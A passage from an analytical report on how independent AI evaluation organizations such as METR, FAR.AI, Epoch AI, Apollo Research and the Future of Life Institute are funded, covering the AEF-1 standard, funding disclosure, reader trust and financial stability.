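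Free model use deserves a separate entry because the supplier can withdraw it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) counted charitable grants as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but company credits as only partly so. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, evaluators who designed a test without controlling its resources never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to repeat and continue tests. It still shows why a list of cash donations can omit resources an evaluator depends on.

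AEF-1, the standard that METR and Transluce helped write, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* is an invitation to the network's public launch in San Diego, where the network planned to release the standard. The speakers came from organizations including Transluce, METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research institute RAND. METR helped launch the forum, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

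Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1 as a set of minimum conditions:

- **Access:** The evaluator can at least put its own open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can also examine the model's internal workings.
- **Resources:** The evaluator has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to do them thoroughly.
- **Analytic autonomy:** The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.
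- **Transparency:** The evaluator explains its methods.

None of these conditions concerns who pays, so an evaluator could meet them whether it charges developers or refuses their money. It is unclear whether AEF-1 also has rules on fees or on naming funders.

The FrontierMath case shows why such rules would be useful. Epoch's test of the released o3 seems to do well on all four conditions. Epoch could query the model, choose its own method and publish a result its client might dislike. It told readers which version of the problem set it had used, though it kept the problems private. But it could have done all of this while keeping OpenAI's funding secret. A rule could require evaluators to state in each report who paid for the work, what the funders received in return, and whether they had any control over the text.

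Even thorough disclosure can't make bad terms acceptable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that excessive developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine an assessment's independence or its "perceived credibility". Disclosing that control may lead readers to trust the assessment less, but it doesn't make the evaluator more independent.

### How readers react to disclosed funding

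NTIA, the US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, says independence is "crucial to sustain public trust" in evaluations. This is an official judgment, not a measurement of public opinion. Medical researchers have measured how readers react to industry funding by changing the funding statement on otherwise similar studies.

For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent each of 503 American specialists in internal medicine short summaries of invented trials of three hypothetical drugs. They randomly varied whether a trial's methods were strong, medium or weak, and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or mentioned no funding. They then asked the physicians how rigorous each trial was, how much confidence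 they had in it, and whether they would prescribe the drug. About half (269) replied.

The physicians recognized good methods and were much more willing to prescribe a drug after a strong trial than after a medium one. The odds ratio was 3.07, which means that a physician with a 50 percent chance of giving a favourable answer after a medium trial would have about a 75 percent chance after a strong one.

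Company funding clearly reduced willingness to prescribe, with an odds ratio of 0.68 compared with no funding statement. This effect was almost as large as that of weak methods compared with medium ones, which had an odds ratio of 0.64. Compared with NIH funding, the odds ratio for company funding was 0.52, which would lower a 50 percent chance of a favourable answer to about 34 percent.

Kesselheim and colleagues found that industry sponsorship reduced the physicians' trust in strong trials about as much as in weak ones, and worried that this could keep good research from influencing treatment. The physicians could learn from the disclosures that a trial might be biased, but not whether it was reliable.

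Their suspicion was still partly reasonable. According to the background section of *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, drug trials with company funding more often report positive conclusions, and internal company documents have revealed selective reporting. Even when a published trial is well designed, the company may have run three trials and published only the one with the best results. The same problem arises when an AI developer can redact a report or choose which results to announce.

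Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* compared three groups of general practitioners and found no evidence that statements about funding or conflicts of interest greatly changed their confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized trial with Dutch psychiatrists, average credibility was 4.64 with a statement of industry funding and 4.76 without one. The difference of 0.12 (95 percent confidence interval −0.28 to 0.47) could easily be due to chance.

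The Dutch psychiatrists reacted much more to a study's findings than to its funding statement. On average, they rated the credibility of studies with negative outcomes at 5.10 and those with positive outcomes at 4.29, and the funding statement made no clear difference to this pattern. If readers of AI evaluations react similarly, an evaluator would gain more trust by publishing an unfavourable result than by improving its funding page.

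These experiments can't settle how people would react to AI evaluators. Physicians know a lot about drug trials and have long had reason to suspect drug companies, while many readers of AI evaluations know neither the methods nor the organizations. The physicians also read short summaries of invented or unfamiliar work, so they couldn't take a research group's record into account. A similar experiment with AI would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show officials and journalists the same evaluation with different statements about who paid for it and who approved the text, then compare how much each affected their trust.

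### Being trusted and deserving trust

Disclosure affects what readers believe more directly than what evaluators do. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* cites a 2005 review that concluded that conflicts of interest act subconsciously, and that disclosing them neither removes bias nor improves research. The review was about researchers' attitudes, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. But its conclusion fits the earlier example of an evaluator that expects to lose $3 million in contracts by writing one harsh report, because the evaluator would still expect to lose the money if it told readers about the contracts.

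Suppose that of 100 models, 50 are safe and 50 are dangerous. An impartial evaluator approves 45 of the safe models and mistakenly approves 5 of the dangerous ones. A lenient evaluator approves the same 45 safe models but 15 dangerous ones. A reader who learns that an evaluator is lenient in this way should lower their confidence that a model it approved is safe from 90% to 75%.

| | Impartial evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
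|---|---|---|
| Models approved | 50 | 60 |
| Share of approved models that are safe | 90 percent | 75 percent |
| Models rejected | 50 | 40 |
| Share of rejected models that are dangerous | 90 percent | 87.5 percent |

Readers who know that an evaluator is lenient should trust its approvals noticeably less than an impartial evaluator's, but its rejections almost as much. Payment is evidence of leniency, not proof. If readers assume that every paid evaluator is lenient, they will trust an impartial evaluator's approvals too little when it discloses its fees. If the impartial evaluator hides its fees, readers will trust its approvals the right amount, but only by luck. They will trust a lenient evaluator's approvals too much if it hides its fees.

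Readers need evidence about the evaluator's work to tell these cases apart. Epoch's April test and Apollo's warning against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 both provided some, and a second team repeating the tests would provide more. Disclosure helps here mainly by showing people which findings to check first. When the details are confidential, outsiders may have to rely on an inspector who can read the contracts and the full evidence, as overseers of financial auditors do.

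The evidence that disclosure helps readers form their own opinions is "scant", according to *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies*, a study of how accurately highly paid physicians disclosed their income in publications. Contributors to a project have a stronger claim to disclosure than ordinary readers do. The FrontierMath mathematicians needed to know about OpenAI's involvement to decide whether to contribute, even if the information would not have changed anyone's trust in the benchmark.

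Voluntary disclosure can also put an honest organization at a disadvantage. Kesselheim and colleagues found that physicians trusted a trial less when it disclosed company funding than when it mentioned no funding. An evaluator that names its clients could therefore look worse than a competitor that takes the same money without disclosing it. Readers could correct for this by distrusting evaluators that disclose nothing, but only if they knew there was something to disclose. A common rule would work better because every evaluator, including those with no payments to report, would have to answer the same questions.

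## How each policy affects the stability of funding

METR refuses developers' money and FAR.AI accepts a limited amount, but their finances in 2024 were fairly similar. METR spent $8.2 million and got 99.7 percent of its revenue from donations, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of its tax return. FAR.AI spent $8.6 million and got 96 percent of its revenue from donations, according to Siviq, a website that reposts tax filings. FAR.AI earned $429,091 from all customers, including any developers, which was 1.8 percent of its revenue. Turning down every developer contract that year would therefore have reduced its revenue by at most 1.8 percent.

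### The finances of five organizations

The table gives the most recent figures for each organization. Reserves are net assets (what an organization owns minus what it owes), except for Apollo Research, which reports how long its money would last.

| Organization | Revenue | Largest donor | Reserves | Developer income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million (2024) | Audacious Project, about $17 million (announced 2024); share unclear | $5.4 million (end of 2024) | None, apart from free tokens (2026) |
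| FAR.AI | $24.3 million (2024) | National Philanthropic Trust, $14.4 million (listed under 2025); share unclear | $22.5 million, of which donors restrict $14.8 million (end of 2024) | At most 1.8 percent from services (2024) |
| Epoch AI | $26.7 million in listed donations (2026) | Coefficient Giving, 98 percent of listed donations (2026) | Unclear | Three projects, amounts unclear (2026) |
| Future of Life Institute | $21.3 million (2024) | Vitalik Buterin (2021); share unclear | $5.1 million (end of 2024), plus an endowment of unclear size | None, under its donation rule (2026) |
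| Apollo Research | Unclear | Unclear; Open Philanthropy gave $3.7 million in two grants (the first in 2023) | About nine months of spending (December 2024) | Some, amount unclear (2024) |

Epoch's 2024 tax return would be a misleading source for this table. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* shows revenue of only $180,010 for that year, more than half of it earned from services. But Epoch AI lists a grant of $4.1 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2024. The return was the new corporation's first, so another organization was presumably still receiving most of Epoch's money.

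FAR.AI's largest donor is also hard to identify. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a compilation of funders' tax filings, attributes the $14.4 million grant to the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages donor-advised funds. The compilation doesn't show who recommended the grant. Grantable dates it to 2025, but funders and recipients often use different accounting years. If FAR.AI recorded the grant in 2024, it made up 59 percent of that year's revenue.

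Kindora's *FAR AI INC* gives a similar total for the trust, $14.6 million over two grants, followed by $4.8 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Kindora also puts total foundation grants to FAR.AI at $5.4 million, which contradicts its own list, so these compilations are only a rough guide.

FAR.AI's 10 percent cap on developer money probably didn't restrict it in 2024. Ten percent of its revenue that year was about $2.4 million, more than five times its total income from services. The cap had been about $800,000 a year earlier, and it tripled because donations tripled. FAR.AI's spending also tripled, but its 2024 revenue was almost three times its spending, so a cap of 10 percent of spending would have been about $860,000.

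### METR's donors and public funders

METR became a separate organization in December 2023. It began 2024 with almost no reserves of its own, since its reserves at the end of the year equalled that year's surplus. Those reserves would have covered about eight months of spending at the 2024 rate.

The grant that changed METR's position came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's part was about $17 million, more than its total 2024 revenue and roughly twice its spending. An organization that small would have had great trouble replacing the grant if it had been lost.

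METR has since found more donors, and now names the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, along with individuals such as Dylan Field and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It doesn't say how much each gave, so it could still depend heavily on one or two of them. Having many donors still helps an organization that loses a large one, because it can ask existing supporters for more before it looks for new ones.

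In late 2025, METR wrote that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. At that rate, the roughly $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026 would last almost five years. METR will probably spend faster, because it has been hiring and taking on larger assessments.

METR also gets some money from two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. It reported no income from services in 2024, so its European contract probably began later. Unlike some donors' budgets, a government's budget doesn't depend on one company's share price, but a new government may have different priorities.

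A large grant can also discourage other donors. One reader of METR's fundraising appeal took the Audacious grant as evidence that METR could raise money outside effective altruism. The reader thought METR did great work but was probably not the best choice for individual donors within the movement. This reasoning makes sense for a donor who wants to fill the largest funding gap, but if many donors followed it, METR would lose the small gifts that make it less dependent on large ones.

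### Company salaries and nonprofit hiring

Developers affect METR's finances even though they pay it nothing, because they compete with it for staff. METR's appeal, *FYI*, explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. METR needs people who can follow those arguments, and many of them could work for the developers instead. METR said that hiring excellent researchers and engineers was the main limit on its work and that fundraising partly determined how many it could recruit.

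In 2024, METR's highest-paid technical employee earned about $244,000. Two of FAR.AI's best-paid staff, a research scientist and a research engineer, each earned a little over $140,000. METR now lists 25 technical staff. If competition from developers forced it to pay each of them another $100,000, it would spend an extra $2.5 million a year, equal to 30 percent of its total 2024 spending.

When developers raise salaries, an evaluator that charges them can try to raise its fees, while METR, which refuses developer money, has to ask its donors for more. The evaluator's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reported income from developers, but Apollo still wanted money to "pay less uncompetitive salaries". Even so, it had filled all five of its recent vacancies with its first choice of candidate, so low pay hadn't stopped it from recruiting, although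 it may have put off people who never applied.

More donations evidently helped METR hire. In June 2026, it credited its donors and strong interest from candidates for new hires, including researchers from leading PhD programs and an experienced chief operating officer. It had also given permanent jobs to some of its best contractors.

### The Future of Life Institute's endowment

The Future of Life Institute hardly needs to raise money. In 2024 it received $85,000 from individual and new donors, according to an earlier version of its finances page, and used its endowment to cover the rest of the roughly $17 million it spent.

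Before Buterin's gift, the institute was small and its income was unsteady. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows that the institute's revenue fell 80 percent, from $2.4 million in 2019 to $482,000 in 2020. In 2021 it received $670.5 million in contributions, which was 94 percent of all the contributions it reported between 2014 and 2024.

Epoch depends on Coefficient about as much as the institute depends on Buterin. But the institute already has Buterin's money, and he can't take it back, while Coefficient decides each time whether to make Epoch another grant. Epoch's other listed donations since 2022 total $2.2 million, less than a tenth of the $22.7 million that Coefficient gave in October 2026 alone. The share of funding from the largest donor is therefore a poor measure of risk unless readers also know how much of the money has already arrived.

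The institute's balance sheet probably understates the stability of its funding. At the end of 2024 it showed only $5.1 million, less than four months of spending, which makes the institute look like the most fragile organization in the table. But its tax return for that year reports $21.1 million in contributions, although the institute counted only $85,000 from individual and new donors. Most likely, a related organization holds the endowment and transfers money when the institute needs it.

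The accounts for 2022 fit this explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* records $372.7 million in grants to charitable organizations that year, about 38 times as much as in 2023. It doesn't list the recipients, but some of the money may have gone to an organization that now holds the endowment.

An endowment protects an organization from donors changing their minds, but not from investment losses. The institute lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, which together equal about 41 percent of what it received in 2021. An evaluator with a small endowment might need to find paying customers after losing the same share.

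The Future of Life Institute's endowment may also run out eventually. In 2025, the institute spent $46.2 million and again raised little. Many endowed institutions spend around 4 or 5 percent of their endowment a year so that it keeps its value. At 4 percent, the institute would need an endowment of about $1.15 billion to sustain its 2025 spending, much more than it received in 2021. It is probably spending the endowment down, unless its investments have done extremely well since 2022.

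The institute could cut its spending by more than half without dismissing any staff, because $26.7 million of its 2025 spending consisted of grants to other organizations. Its grantees would lose that money, but its remaining costs would be about $19.5 million a year, which an endowment of $487 million could cover at a withdrawal rate of 4%. METR could not cut its spending in this way, because it employs people to do the work itself.

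A new evaluator could hardly copy this approach. With an annual payout of 4 percent, covering METR's 2024 spending would require an endowment of about $206 million, or 12 times METR's share of the Audacious grant.

### Apollo Research's search for long-term donors

Apollo started with donations. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1.5 million in June 2023, and Open Philanthropy later added $2.2 million for general support. The Frontier Model Forum says Apollo's grant from the AI Safety Fund, which developers help finance, was for a single project. That grant therefore wouldn't have given Apollo a lasting income.

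By December 2024, Apollo had contracts with governments and frontier developers, as well as donations from many sources. It had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. It was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year over the long term. The time its leaders spent on fundraising had "meaningfully detracted" from their technical work and management. Apollo said fundraising was the one problem from the previous year that it had been unable to solve.

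The cost of time spent on fundraising barely appears in tax filings. FAR.AI, for example, reported no fundraising expenses in 2024, when it received $23.3 million in donations. People presumably spent time writing proposals and meeting donors, but FAR.AI's accounts don't record that time as a fundraising expense.

Apollo's finances were otherwise in reasonable order. Its spending stayed within 3 percent of its budget in each of the first three quarters of 2024. Its reserves covered about nine months on average, and it aimed never to let them fall below six. METR had eight months of reserves at about the same time. The two measures aren't identical, but they suggest that developer contracts had not made Apollo much more secure than METR.

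Developers pay for only some of Apollo's work. In 2024, Apollo also studied the internal workings of AI models and had a small governance team. It argued that research on models' internal workings mostly followed the developers' research directions, and that an outside organization should take a different approach. Few developers would pay for research intended to be independent of their plans, so Apollo wanted a large donor to support it.

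Apollo later became a company and raised money from investors. The earlier update suggests that donors were not offering the kind of money it would have needed to grow as a nonprofit, though Apollo did not blame a shortage of donations for the change. Investors can provide a large sum at once, but the company will eventually have to earn enough to satisfy them.

### Losing a customer and losing a donor

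Nonprofits tend to lose contract income and donations in different ways. Suppose one nonprofit gets all its income from a single foundation, which has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year. Another gets its income in equal parts from contracts with five developers, each with a 20 percent chance of leaving. The second nonprofit loses more on average, 20 percent of its income a year instead of 10, and has a 67 percent chance of losing at least one developer. But if the developers decide independently, it has about a 6 percent chance of losing more than half its income, compared with 10 percent for the first nonprofit.

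Developers might not make their funding decisions independently. A harsh report on one company could make the others reluctant to fund the nonprofit that published it, and a slump in AI investment could lead several to cut their budgets at the same time. The slump could also hit donors whose wealth is in AI shares, so combining donations with developer contracts protects a nonprofit less than it seems to.

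Epoch's list of clients shows more than one job each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but only one each for Anthropic and xAI. The latter two might have been dissatisfied, had no more work to offer, or hired Epoch again for jobs too small to list. Whatever the reason, an organization can't treat a developer's first contract as a regular source of income.

OpenAI gave Epoch two more projects in 2026, despite the FrontierMath dispute and the low score that Epoch had published for o3. This is only weak evidence against the idea that developers always drop an evaluator that embarrasses them. Both projects concerned FrontierMath, which Epoch had created, so OpenAI could not easily have gone to a competitor.

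Donations can be irregular too. Coefficient's main grants to Epoch were $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The 40 percent fall in 2024 might reflect less support or a grant for a shorter period. The first three grants came 12 months apart, but the fourth came after 18. An organization funded this irregularly needs reserves even if its donor never loses interest.

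The Future of Life Institute's drop in funding in 2020 is another partial example. The institute cut its spending by almost two-thirds that year, although it still had $2.4 million in reserve. It isn't clear whether funding fell because donors had changed their priorities or because an earlier multi-year gift had ended.

Coefficient's support for several of these nonprofits creates a further risk. Besides Epoch, it has funded FAR.AI and Redwood Research, and it funded Apollo before it changed its own name. If Coefficient lost interest in AI safety, these organizations would all be looking for new donors at the same time. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its supporters, so it might suffer less directly, but it would soon face more competition for its own donors. Developer contracts would be most valuable then, but a strict cap like FAR.AI's would prevent them from replacing much of the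 lost income.

### Whether policy makes the difference

The table is weak evidence that refusing developer money works well financially, because it would not include an organization that refused the money and then closed. METR and the Future of Life Institute both refuse it and have substantial support, but the institute would not need developers' money even if it were willing to take it.

METR is a better test because it was already refusing payment before it received its first large institutional grant. But it had advantages that a new evaluator would lack, including early work on GPT-4 and Claude and free use of the developers' models. Donors may have been paying for that experience as much as for METR's independence.

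Judging by FAR.AI and Epoch, donors don't insist that nonprofits refuse all money from developers. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 while offering paid consulting to developers. Epoch received its largest grant the same year it worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both do a lot of work besides judging developers' unreleased models, so their donors may worry less about conflicts of interest. FAR.AI, for example, spent only about a third of its 2024 budget on its research programs. Much of the rest went to events, a shared office for researchers and grants to others.

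Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, was also an unpaid director of METR in 2024. This tie between the organizations makes it less likely that donors support one and avoid the other because of a deep disagreement about developer money.

Apollo, METR and FAR.AI are similar enough in age to compare, and all three test frontier models. Only Apollo said publicly that it struggled to find long-term donors, even though it had income from developers. Donors may have thought Apollo could earn what it needed, and given instead to organizations that couldn't. They may just as easily have preferred METR's research or heard more about it. If the first explanation is right, developer fees partly replace donations, so accepting them raises an organization's income by less than the value of the contracts.

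An organization that changed its policy while its work stayed the same would provide better evidence. METR is the closest example, because it once accepted gifts from developers' employees and now refuses them. The $71 million it announced in August 2026 suggests it can afford the stricter rule. But METR has not published how much employees used to give or when it stopped accepting their money, so outsiders can't calculate what the change cost it.
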